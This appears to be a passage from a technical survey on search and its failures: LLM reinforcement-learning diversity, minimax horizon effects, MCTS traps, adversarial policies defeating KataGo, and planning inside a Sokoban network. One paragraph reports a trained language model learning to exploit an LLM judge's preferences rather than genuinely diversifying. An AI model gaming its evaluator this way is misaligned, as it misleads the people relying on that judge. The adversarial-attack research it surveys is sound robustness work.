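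Stopping training early is a simpler option. With a related training method, stopping after 5 passes instead of 20 raised pass@256 on Minerva from 77.9% to 79.4% but lowered pass@1 from 38.9% to 36.0%. These results all count independent attempts, so they do not show whether the model would also choose more varied branches after backtracking.

Another approach is to sample more rollouts per problem, so that rare solutions appear more often. *BroRL* (2025) does this, and in its simulations a large enough number of rollouts stopped correct answers from losing probability. When Yue and colleagues increased the rollouts per problem from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the untrained model still overtook the trained one.

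Some methods reward variety directly, but the result depends on how they measure it. Lee and colleagues tested a version of DIVER that rewards solutions for using different equations. On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised pass@1 from GRPO's 37.1% to 39.4% and left pass@32 almost unchanged, but the average number of solution methods fell from 1.76 to 1.57. On the 3-billion-parameter model, that number rose slightly, from 1.79 to 1.88, still well below the 2.30 before training. When they then rewarded the variety of methods as judged by a language model, the trained model learned to exploit the judge's preferences without using a wider range of methods.

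## Errors that come from game-tree search itself

A language model that searches by writing out its steps can return to the wrong state or lose track of which branches it has tried. A game program avoids both errors because it stores positions in memory and restores them exactly. Some game programs examine every move down to a fixed depth, so within that depth they skip no branches, unlike the language models described by Lu and colleagues' formula. These programs still choose bad moves because they evaluate the positions where the search stops inaccurately or combine those evaluations in a misleading way.

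### Minimax and the horizon effect

Chess programs have traditionally chosen moves by minimax. The program follows every sequence of moves to a fixed depth, measured in plies (one ply is one move by one player). It scores the final positions with an evaluation function, which might just count the pieces. It then works back to the current position, assuming that it will always pick the move that is best for itself and that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program.

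Suppose White has two possible moves, and outcomes are scored from −1 (White loses) to +1 (White wins). After the first move, nine of Black's ten replies lead to +1 and the tenth leads to −1. After the second move, all ten replies lead to +0.5. Minimax scores the first move −1 because Black will choose the tenth reply, so it plays the second move.

The evaluation function has no information about what happens after the last ply. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named the resulting errors the horizon effect. The standard example comes from Berliner's *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974). A black pawn attacks White's bishop on a4, and Black's pawns can trap the bishop if it retreats. The program searches three plies ahead and then follows any captures before it scores the position.

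The program first searches the bishop move to b3. Black advances a pawn to c4, White makes any move, and the search shows that Black will capture the bishop. The program then tries a pawn move to e5, which attacks a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, so Black's best reply is to take the pawn on e5. White now moves the bishop to b3, which reaches the three-ply limit. No capture wins the bishop at this point, so the program evaluates the line as losing only a pawn. But Black can still play the pawn to c4, and White loses the bishop as well.

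On its next turn, the program would probably give up a rook for a bishop to delay the loss again. Berliner had seen programs go on like this for five or six moves, turning a comfortable lead into a hopeless position. Some programs of the time searched two plies further along the line they preferred. This exposed threats that took one move to carry out, but not slower ones.

The same effect can make a program take a small gain too early. In another of Berliner's positions, White can win a knight by pushing an advanced pawn immediately. Two quiet bishop moves would instead guarantee that the pawn becomes a queen, but the queen appears only after the third ply, so the program takes the knight.

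### When searching deeper gives worse decisions

Searching deeper usually makes a chess program stronger. Around 1980, however, Donald Beal and Dana Nau independently found games in which deeper search consistently makes decisions worse, an effect researchers call lookahead pathology.

Searching deeper can make a program's judgments less accurate because minimax picks out extreme scores, and extreme scores are often mistakes. For example, a game might have five moves in every position, with exactly one winning move whenever the player can win, and an evaluation function that misjudges each position with probability 10%, independently of the others. In a lost position all five moves lose, so a one-ply search wrongly returns a win if the function misjudges any of the five resulting positions. The probability of this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. In a won position, the search returns a loss only if the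 function misjudges the result of the winning move and judges the other four correctly, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 7%. Repeating the calculation with these error rates shows that a two-ply search misjudges 29% of lost positions and 31% of won ones, roughly triple the original 10%.

*Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) compares two artificial games that differ only in how similar nearby positions are. In both, the players take turns dividing a board into equal sections and keeping one, until a single square is left and decides the winner. In a P-game, each square is a win or a loss at random. In an N-game, every move adds or subtracts one point, and the total of the moves leading to a square decides whether it is a win or a loss, so positions reached by mostly the same moves tend to have the same result.

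Nau simulated 3,200 games of each kind and measured how often minimax preferred a winning move to a losing one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives results for games seven moves long.

| Plies searched | P-game, two moves per turn | P-game, five moves per turn | N-game, five moves per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.2% | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 76.9% | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 77.7% | 55.9% | 99.2% |
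| 4 | 79.7% | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 81.1% | 53.8% | 99.8% |

In the P-game with five moves per turn, searching deeper made the program's choices closer to random, but at six plies the evaluation function became exact and every decision was correct. Nau also proved that when an evaluation function's errors are sufficiently independent and a game has enough moves per turn, searching deeper makes it more likely that all available moves get the same score, so the program has to choose among them at random.

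Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, studied how several conditions combine. A high branching factor (many moves per position) makes pathology more likely because the program has more chances to misjudge a move. With two moves instead of five, the 41% error rate in the example above would be 19%. Similarity between nearby positions makes pathology less likely. If all five moves in a won position were winning, the program would miss the win only by misjudging all five, which would happen one time in 100,000. An evaluation function with only a few possible scores makes pathology more likely because it produces more ties.

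Nau and colleagues found pathology in parts of real games too, including two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle. In *Error Minimizing Minimax*, Wilson, Parker and Nau argue that games that are not pathological overall probably contain pathological subtrees. So a program that benefits from deeper search on average may still choose worse moves in some positions when it searches deeper.

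Sudden endings are another reason ordinary chess seldom shows this pathology. Nau reports Judea Pearl's result that, in one class of games, the evaluation error must fall by more than half with each extra ply to prevent pathology. The pathology disappeared when Pearl added endings at random throughout the tree. When a deeper search reaches the end of a game, it uses the actual result instead of an estimate.

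### How Monte Carlo tree search averages its results

Minimax searches every move, which is impractical in Go because there are so many. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) mostly searches the moves that look best so far. Each pass starts at the current position and follows moves down the stored tree until it reaches a new position. The program adds that position to the tree and estimates its value, either with an evaluation function or by playing random moves to the end of the game. It then updates the average result of every position along the way.

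The most widely used version is UCT, short for Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees. At each position s, it chooses the move leading to the position s′ with the highest value of

Q(s′) + c × √(log n(s) / n(s′)).

Here Q is the average result so far, n is the number of visits, and c is a constant that controls exploration. The second term is large for moves with few visits. Suppose a position has had 100 visits, 85 through a move averaging 0.6 and 15 through a move averaging 0.5. With c = 0.4, the formula gives 0.69 for the first move and 0.72 for the second, so the next pass tries the second. On the opponent's turns, UCT reverses the signs to select moves that are bad for the program.

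Averaging can hide a refutation, a reply that defeats an otherwise good-looking move. If UCT has tried each of Black's ten replies equally often in the earlier example, White's first move averages 0.8, even though its minimax value is −1, and so looks better than the safe move at 0.5. UCT corrects this gradually, because once it has found Black's winning reply, it sends most of Black's later visits there. As the number of visits grows without limit, its averages converge to the minimax values. But *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2024) cites earlier work showing that, in the worst case, the time this takes grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

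Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, calculate how much work it takes to correct an average. If n visits have averaged v and every later visit returns +1, raising the average to a target τ takes

n × (τ − v) / (1 − τ)

more visits. The same reasoning applies to a falling average. If a move has averaged 0.8 over 1,000 visits and every later visit is a loss, bringing the average down to −0.7 takes another 5,000 visits.

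A misleading start can therefore add many passes to the search. In one artificial game, a losing first move had better average results than the winning move until the search found the opponent's plan. When the winning side's plan was short and the opponent's was long, UCT needed about 560 passes to settle on the winning move if its first samples happened to favour that move, and about 3,800 if they favoured the losing one.

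### Traps in chess

In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010), the same team looked for this weakness in chess. They define a search trap as a position, reached by a player's own bad move, from which the opponent can force a win within a few plies (single moves by either player). In a level-5 trap, the opponent wins on the fifth ply, which is their third move. A trap resembles a dead end in a puzzle, but a player cannot take back a move made on the board, so the program has to recognise the trap while it is still searching.

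Traps were common. In about 12% of the positions the team examined 47 plies into grandmaster games, the player could move into a trap of level 5 or less. A minimax search one ply deeper than the trap's level always finds it. The team let UCT examine as many positions as minimax and recorded the values it assigned on four boards. The correct value of every trap move is −1.

| Level of the trap | UCT's preferred move | Minimax's preferred move | Trap move |
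|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

On the level-5 board, UCT valued a move that loses by force only 0.01 below its preferred move. It ranked the trap move lower on all four boards, so it would have avoided these particular losses, but with margins this small, a little sampling noise could reverse the order. The team expected UCT to have even more trouble with moves that lose a piece rather than the game.

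To check whether UCT had simply visited the trap positions too rarely, the researchers started the search inside the trap, so every pass went through it, and allowed ten times the effort that minimax needed. UCT found the forced win in the level-3 trap, and its estimate fell quickly to −1. In the deeper traps its estimate generally stayed above −0.15, although some runs on the level-7 trap found the win after about five times minimax's effort.

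UCT had spent the extra effort at the wrong depth. In the level-5 trap, it spent nearly 70% of its time on positions deeper than the fifth ply, and in the level-7 trap, nearly 95% on positions deeper than the seventh. The opponent needs a few exact moves to win. If the opponent has 30 moves each turn and only one wins, random choices find all three winning moves in a level-5 trap once in 27,000 tries. Until UCT finds them, little in its search results favors the start of that line over any other.

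A better evaluation function did not remove the difference between UCT and minimax search. When Ramanujan and colleagues gave UCT the evaluation function from GNU Chess, UCT with 50,000 passes per move was only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search using the same function. But when neither method had any chess knowledge and both judged unfinished games by random play, UCT scored 94% against a four-ply minimax search that used a similar amount of computation. The team attributes UCT's success in Go partly to the rarity of traps in that game. A Go player wins by holding more territory over the whole board, so one move seldom ends the game.

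These experiments predate programs that use neural networks to guide the search. In *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids with State Evaluations*, Baier and Winands (2018) observe that search with learned evaluation seems to avoid traps surprisingly well, but they still expect MCTS to fall into traps more easily than minimax, whatever the evaluation function.

### When more visits give worse decisions

UCT wastes extra visits in a trap. Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether extra visits can also make its choices worse, as extra depth can for minimax. They built artificial games in which every position is a win for one side. A player in a won position always has at least one winning move, and each of the other moves loses with a probability called the critical rate. At a rate of 0, every move from a won position wins, while at a rate of 1 only one does.

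The effect of averaging is easiest to see when each position has two moves and the critical rate is 1. The table compares the positions after a player's winning move with those after the losing move.

| Plies after the move | Share won for the player, after the winning move | Share won for the player, after the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
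| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| 6 | 34.4% | 32.8% |

The gap between the two moves' average values halves with every ply. In general, with b moves per position and a critical rate of γ, each ply multiplies the gap by 1 − γ(1 − 1/b). A program with perfect evaluations of every position would choose correctly after looking one ply ahead, but averaging over a deep, evenly explored tree would give the two moves almost the same value.

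Nguyen and Ramanujan's theorem makes this precise. At a critical rate of 1, UCT with N visits shows lookahead pathology, even with perfect evaluation, if

c ≥ √(N³ / (2 log N)).

A constant this large makes UCT visit all moves equally, whatever their averages. For 10,000 visits, c would have to be at least 233,000, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues used 0.4 in chess. The theorem therefore shows one way averaging can fail, but not that UCT fails at settings anyone would use.

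The experiments covered much lower values of c. The researchers generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran UCT for between 10 and 100,000 passes. UCT evaluated positions using random scores drawn from the range that the chess program Stockfish gives to winning or losing positions. At a critical rate of 1, more passes led UCT to choose worse moves at every setting tested. At 0.9, this happened mainly with many moves per position and high values of c, and at 0.5 it almost never happened.

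Whether this affects real chess depends on how often chess resembles the high-rate games. Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep Stockfish searches to decide who was winning, and found critical rates above 0.9 in about 40–50% of the positions they sampled. That figure probably overstates the danger, because they ignored draws and counted any change in who was ahead as a change from winning to losing, so a slightly inaccurate move in a nearly level position would count as a losing one. The artificial games also gave neighbouring positions independent evaluation errors, while a real evaluation function tends to make similar errors on similar positions.

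Minimax did no better in these games, showing pathology at critical rates as low as 0.5. This happened even with two moves per position and a finely graded evaluation function, where Nau and colleagues' results would lead us to expect little pathology. Nguyen and Ramanujan do not resolve this conflict. UCT showed little or no pathology in P-games, where Nau had found that deeper minimax searches could do harm.

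## How learned move choice and evaluation mislead Go programs

The UCT programs in those experiments evaluated positions with handwritten rules, random play or artificial scores. The strongest Go programs instead use neural networks trained, mostly on the programs' games against themselves, to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate positions. These programs play far better than any human, but their searches can neglect an important move because the network gives it a low probability, or reach the right position and evaluate it incorrectly.

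### How AlphaZero learns from its own games

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained its Go program AlphaGo first on the games of expert human players and then on games against itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned only from games against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes how KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, uses a version of the same procedure.

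For any position, the network produces a probability for each legal move, called the prior, and an estimate of the player's chance of winning, called the value. The program plays a game against itself, running a Monte Carlo tree search guided by the priors and values before each move. The more visits a move gets in the search, the more likely the program is to play it. After the game, training adjusts the priors to match the search's visits and the values to match the game's result.

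Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write this as a quantity that training reduces. Leaving out a term that keeps the network's parameters small, it is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(a),

where z is the result of the game, v is the network's value, π(a) is the share of visits that went to move a, and P(a) is that move's prior. Suppose a move has a prior of 40% and receives 600 of the search's 800 visits. Training then raises its prior towards 75%, so the next search examines it sooner. The search usually chooses better moves than the priors alone would, so copying its visits improves the network, which in turn improves the search.

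Self-play training can also entrench a mistake. If a good move has a very low prior and the search never visits it, its training target is zero, which makes the next search even less likely to visit it. Programs can add random noise to the priors during self-play so that the search occasionally visits such moves, but a visit helps only if the network's evaluation or the rest of the search then shows that the move is good.

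### How a low prior delays a move

On each pass through the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

As in UCT, Q is the move's average value so far, n is its number of visits, and c controls exploration. P is the move's prior, and N is the number of visits to the position. UCT gives an untried move an unlimited bonus, so it tries every move at least once. Here an untried move's bonus is only c × P × √N, which can stay small for a very long time.

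Suppose c is 1.5 and the search scores an untried move 0.1 below its favourite. The untried move gets its first visit when 1.5 × P × √N exceeds 0.1, which happens at

N = (0.1 / (1.5 × P))².

A move with a prior of 0.1% gets its first visit after about 4,400 visits to the position. Dividing the prior by ten multiplies the delay by a hundred, so a move with a prior of 0.01% gets its first visit after about 440,000. If either move continues to look 0.1 worse, its second visit comes after four times as many visits to the position as its first, and its third after nine times as many.

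| Prior | Visits to the position before the move's first visit | Visits to the move out of 65,536 | Visits to the move out of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 44 | 38 | 474 |
| 0.1% | about 4,400 | 3 | 47 |
| 0.01% | about 440,000 | 0 | 4 |

These figures ignore the favourite's own bonus. If the favourite has a prior of 90% and nearly all the visits, including its bonus raises the two longer delays to about 6,100 and 460,000. The example also keeps c and the gap of 0.1 fixed. KataGo increases c as visits accumulate and scores an untried move as the position's average value minus a penalty that grows with the total prior of the moves already tried. Real delays therefore vary, but the effect of the prior is similar.

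N counts only visits to the position where the choice arises. A position several moves ahead receives a fraction of the search's visits, so the search may need to be much larger before it tries an unlikely reply there.

The search can still find a good move that it first visits late if the network gives the resulting position a high value, because the search then visits the move more often. If the network undervalues that position too, the search continues to neglect the move.

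### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, and lost only the fourth. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of that game. Commentators called Lee's move 78 brilliant and AlphaGo's reply, move 79, a mistake.

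NPR's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo's value network estimated its chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and that the estimate fell sharply at move 87. AlphaGo made only three moves in between, because Go numbers both players' moves together. It never recovered and resigned after move 180.

AlphaGo's search had probably examined Lee's move little or not at all before he played it. Uberdude, in the Go forum discussion *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, recalls an interview in which Hassabis said the program gave move 78 a probability of less than 1 in 10,000. Uberdude suggests that this number came from the policy network. If so, under the assumptions of the worked example, the search would have needed more than 440,000 visits to the position before Lee's move to examine the move even once. AlphaGo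 would have had little earlier analysis to reuse when Lee played it.

But a low prior for move 78 can't explain the estimate of 70% at move 79, because by then every pass of the search started from a position that included Lee's stone. Either the value network misjudged the new position, or the priors directed the search away from the moves that mattered next, or both. The published figures don't show how much each contributed.

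The sudden drop in AlphaGo's estimate, a few moves after it was 70%, is better evidence than the loss itself that the program had missed something it could have found earlier. Even if the 70% estimate was right, about three in ten such games should end in a loss. In June 2016, AlphaGo team member Aja Huang said the team had fixed the weakness and the program now kept its advantage after move 78.

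David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, linked the loss to the way the program learns. In remarks published by the news site beSUCCESS, he said that because AlphaGo improves by playing itself, it is "hard to say when and where holes in its knowledge will occur".

### Passing at the wrong moment

Timbers and colleagues searched for such weaknesses automatically. They trained their own version of AlphaZero, then trained a second program, the attacker, to beat it. The attacker used AlphaZero's priors to predict AlphaZero's replies. This version of AlphaZero was strong, and its policy network alone won every game against two older Go programs, Pachi and GNU Go. The attacker learned to beat AlphaZero reliably at every amount of search the team tried, although it took longer to find a winning strategy when AlphaZero searched more.

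The attacker won by exploiting how the game ends. A Go player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. The attacker kept playing until the board was nearly full. AlphaZero then passed, the attacker passed too, and the scoring rules gave the attacker the win. Until then, AlphaZero's network had predicted a win for AlphaZero.

Both of the network's outputs contributed to this mistake. It gave passing a very low prior, so passing did not appear in the search tree until near the end of the game. When the search examined a pass, the network gave it a value of 1.0, meaning a certain win. Further search could correct the value, and in one case lowered it to 0.23, but by then the pass had so many visits that the program chose it anyway.

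The program plays the move with the most visits rather than the highest average value, so the search can correct its estimate of a move too late to change the choice. For example, if passing has taken 600 of a search's 800 visits, no other move can have more than 200, and the program will pass even if passing now has the lowest average. The network may also have slowed the correction by giving a low prior to the opponent's reply, a second pass that would end the game and reveal the true result.

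Human players would have removed the attacker's dead stones before scoring and counted the game as a win for AlphaZero, so the attack depended on a computer scoring rule. Timbers and colleagues suspect that boards like these appeared only at the very start of AlphaZero's self-play training, and that it later stopped evaluating them as losses. In chess, their method beat an early version of AlphaZero but not later ones. The researchers think the attacker never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. Those versions may therefore still have had weaknesses.

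Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in KataGo. Their attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. In 247 of the 250 games they examined, KataGo passed and lost. After KataGo's last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% and predicted a winning margin of about 135 points on average. KataGo was in fact one move from losing by about 86 points. The optional features that help it play under human scoring were off, so it lost under rules it had trained on.

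A little search fixed this. When KataGo made eight visits per move, the attacker's win rate fell to 15%, and at 32 visits the attack no longer worked. A slower attacker that also simulated KataGo's search won 88% of games at eight visits but only 8% at sixteen. A short search can reach the second pass, which ends the game, so KataGo can use the actual result under the rules instead of the network's estimate.

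### The cyclic attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing too early and trained another attacker, which found a weakness that search did much less to correct. The attack exploits how stones are captured. Connected stones of one colour form a group, which stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point. When the opponent fills the last empty point it touches, the whole group is captured.

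The attacker leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring and captures it, which usually decides the game. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first. The network typically puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

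The attacker won all 1,048 of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a level at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It won 82% of 50 games at one million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million. These samples are too small to establish that the last two rates differ, but the attack clearly still worked at ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

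The attacker is generally weak at Go and loses to human amateurs, but people can learn its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. The attack has beaten other Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, though the original attacker won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against those two without further training.

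### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether three changes could protect a Go program. They trained new attackers against each defended network. The table gives the results and the number of visits the defending program made per move. The attackers always used 600.

| Defending network | Attack | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, compared with the network's |
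|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | original ring | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | revised ring | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | gift of two stones | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more attack positions | larger ring | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
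| KataGo after nine rounds against new attackers | ring from the ninth round | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against new attackers | ring from a separately trained attacker | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Transformer | revised ring | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

KataGo's developer had introduced the first defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions partway through a cyclic attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The program learned to defeat the original attacker, but new attackers found other cyclic attacks that worked. One attacker also found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and cannot make the expected recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

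The developer then added positions from two of the new attacks. By May 2024, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the revised ring attack's from 65% to 3%. But another attacker, fine-tuned against the May 2024 network, won 56% of games even when KataGo made 65,536 visits per move. Its ring was larger and more elongated than the original. The variations make little difference to a human player, because the defence is still to capture the stones inside the ring.

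The second defence alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. It soon won more than 95% of games against that attacker at 256 visits per move. But after nine rounds, both another attacker from the same series and a separately trained one could beat it. It had also become weaker at ordinary play, with the original network winning 66% of games against it when both used 4,096 visits.

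For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. A convolutional network processes the board through small overlapping windows, while a transformer can compare distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional network judged whether a group was safe using a local method that failed on large groups. But the transformer had the same weakness. Even the original attacker, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

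The transformer result is strong evidence that the weakness does not require convolution, but it is weaker evidence about how much compute someone would need to attack a highly trained transformer. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer for 563 GPU-days, while the attacker had used 2,632 in total, most of them to learn the original attack on KataGo. With 32,768 visits per move, the transformer played at about the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals. The team acknowledges that a much deeper transformer might not have the weakness.

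Tseng and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which a network combining convolution with a transformer was more robust than a purely convolutional one of similar size, but still misjudged some of the cyclic positions. They did not test the attack on the larger networks that KataGo's developer began releasing in May 2024, so their results do not show whether it works on those.

### What extra search corrected

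More search lowered the attackers' win rates, but the size of the drop varied widely between attacks. At 4,096 visits, search nearly stopped one of the ring attacks on the network from the nine-round defence, but another attack on the same network still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Search also made attackers slower to train, since each training game took longer. But the defended programs needed a larger increase in search to beat the strongest attackers than to beat copies of themselves.

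The contrast with the passing attack suggests why. After a mistaken pass, the game can end on the next move, so the search soon finds the real result. In a cyclic attack, the ring may be many moves from capture. Until the search gets close to the capture, the network is likely to make the same mistake in almost every position the search reaches, and averaging its estimates does not cancel out an error they share.

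The priors may also slow the correction. If the network rates a ring as safe, it is unlikely to give high priors to the opponent's capturing moves or to its own defensive ones. By the worked example, a move with a prior of 0.1% that keeps looking 0.1 worse than the favourite would receive three visits out of 65,536. Neither team measured the priors of the crucial moves, so their results don't show how much of the failure comes from neglected moves and how much from wrong values.

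Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activations on two boards that differed by a single stone, which determined whether KataGo's stones formed a ring. A few activations in layer 26 differed strongly, while those in earlier layers were similar. Training on attack positions changed the same activations in a similar way. This suggests that the fault is at least partly in how the network evaluates rings, though the comparison does not explain how the network reaches its wrong estimate.

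### Why self-play is the main suspect

Several strong Go programs, including some from different teams, share the cyclic weakness. All of them were trained mainly by playing against themselves. After finding the weakness in a transformer, Tseng and colleagues concluded that self-play was the likely remaining cause, although they did not rule out a more general limitation of deep learning.

Self-play could preserve the error because both players use the same network. If the network evaluates a ring as safe, one player doesn't try to capture it and the other doesn't defend it. The game then ends without a capture, which appears to confirm that the ring was safe. A separately trained attacker breaks this pattern because it is rewarded for beating KataGo, even with a strategy that fails against other opponents.

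Idealised forms of self-play approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training, however, covers only a tiny part of the game, and the program's own priors help determine which part. A program that beats its current self may therefore still lose to a very different opponent, even a weak one.

But a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation. The defended networks trained on many positions where the safety of a ring decided the game, and they still failed when the ring's size or the stones inside it changed. They seem to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general rule an amateur would apply. A clearer test of self-play would be to train an equally strong Go program from the start against a much more varied set of opponents, and then train new attackers against it. Tseng and colleagues proposed methods of this kind but did not test them.

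## Search learned inside game-playing networks

The Go programs keep their search tree outside the network, which only suggests moves and evaluates positions. Researchers have also looked for search in the activations of networks that play without an external search program.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes planning from search. It defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. A network can therefore have a plan without having searched for it.

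### Planned moves in a Sokoban network

The team studied a Sokoban network with 1.3 million parameters, built to a design that Guez and colleagues published in 2019. It was trained with reinforcement learning on levels with four boxes on a 10 × 10 board. Solving a level earned 10 points, pushing a box onto a target earned 1, and each move subtracted 0.1.

The network is recurrent, meaning it carries activations over from one move to the next. It has three layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board.

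To look for a plan, Taufeeque and colleagues used probes, simple formulas trained to predict something from a network's activations. One probe predicted which way a box would next leave each square, and it was right about at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. This shows only a correlation, because the network might not use the information the probe reads, so the researchers changed the activations until the probe gave a different direction and checked whether the box went that way. It did in 49% of cases, or 83% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them.

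A probe for the agent's own moves also predicted them fairly well, but changing the activations it read altered the agent's move in only 7% of cases, or 21% by the more lenient count. A probe's accuracy was therefore a poor guide to which activations controlled the network's behaviour.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that individual channels store planned moves directly. A high number at a square in a "box right" channel means the network will push a box right from that square. Of the 96 channels, 59 store paths for the boxes, the agent or both. Some of these cover roughly the next ten steps, and others steps 10 to 50. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second crossing until the first is over.

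When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 58%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by about 10%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41%.

### How the network extends a plan and abandons it

The network builds its plan from both ends, first raising the numbers on squares next to boxes and targets. Each layer then computes a square's new numbers from the 3 × 3 window around it, using learned weights that extend a path by one square. Some weights extend paths forward from a box and others backward from a target. The weights for turning are weaker than those for going straight, so a path usually turns only when something blocks it.

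The network abandons a blocked path by spreading negative values back along it. These values appear at walls and other obstacles, and the same weights that extend a path carry them backward, so the path fades from its blocked end. Channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, and the strongest direction usually wins. When the leading path fades, it stops suppressing the weaker one, which can then grow.

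In one level, a path growing backward from the target reached a junction and continued straight instead of turning. It later turned at a wall and then ran into another wall. Negative numbers spread back from the second wall and weakened the path at the junction. A path that turned at the junction then replaced it and eventually joined the path growing from the box.

To test this explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative number at the second wall positive. The path no longer faded, and the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated the test at moments in 512 levels where a plan had suddenly weakened beside a negative number. Making the number positive prevented the weakening in 85% of cases in long-term channels and 49% in short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative numbers in short-term channels, such as the competition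 between directions. The experiment shows that negative numbers cause much of this backtracking.

It is less clear whether this counts as search. The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search, because the researchers found no stored values for competing plans. The 2025 study found competing paths and a way of choosing between them, but the paths compete square by square, and a path's strength does not measure how good the complete plan is. The network usually picks the shorter route, but only because that route connects first. When the researchers gave it two partly built routes, each two squares from completion, it chose the 13-move route over the 7-move one.

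Long plans also fade before they are complete. On a 40 × 40 board, activations died out after 10 to 15 squares. Strengthening the weights that maintain the plan let the network solve a 40 × 40 version of the level above, but strengthening them too much could trap the plan in a loop and prevent backtracking.

### Walking in circles to gain time

The network plans better with more time because a path grows only a few squares per move. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) gave it six "thinking steps" at the start of a level, during which it ran but its moves had no effect. This raised its success rate by 4.7%. Without the extra time, in the levels it needed that time to solve, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

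The network also gains time on its own by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, usually starting within the first five moves. A four-move circle lowers the score by 0.4 points. If we ignore the smaller rewards for placing boxes, the circle is worthwhile when the extra time raises the chance of solving the level, which earns 10 points, by more than 4 percentage points.

Plan accuracy, measured with the box probe, improved by 0.96 points per step during circles and 0.60 points per step at comparable times outside them. This correlation is only weak evidence that circling helps the network plan, because plans were also worse when a circle began and so had more room to improve. Interventions give better evidence. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps,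 the network made the same moves afterward for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Circles therefore helped mainly by giving the network more time to plan.

To test whether training rewards this behaviour, the team trained new networks that could also stand still. The penalty was always 0.1 points for moving and between 0.05 and 0.1 for standing still. The lower the penalty for standing still, the more the networks did so instead of walking in circles, but the total time they spent on the two stayed roughly constant. This is causal evidence that the reward influences how the networks gain time. They still walked in a few circles when the penalty for standing still was low, so some circles may be accidental.

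### How overwriting a plan differs from writing a trace

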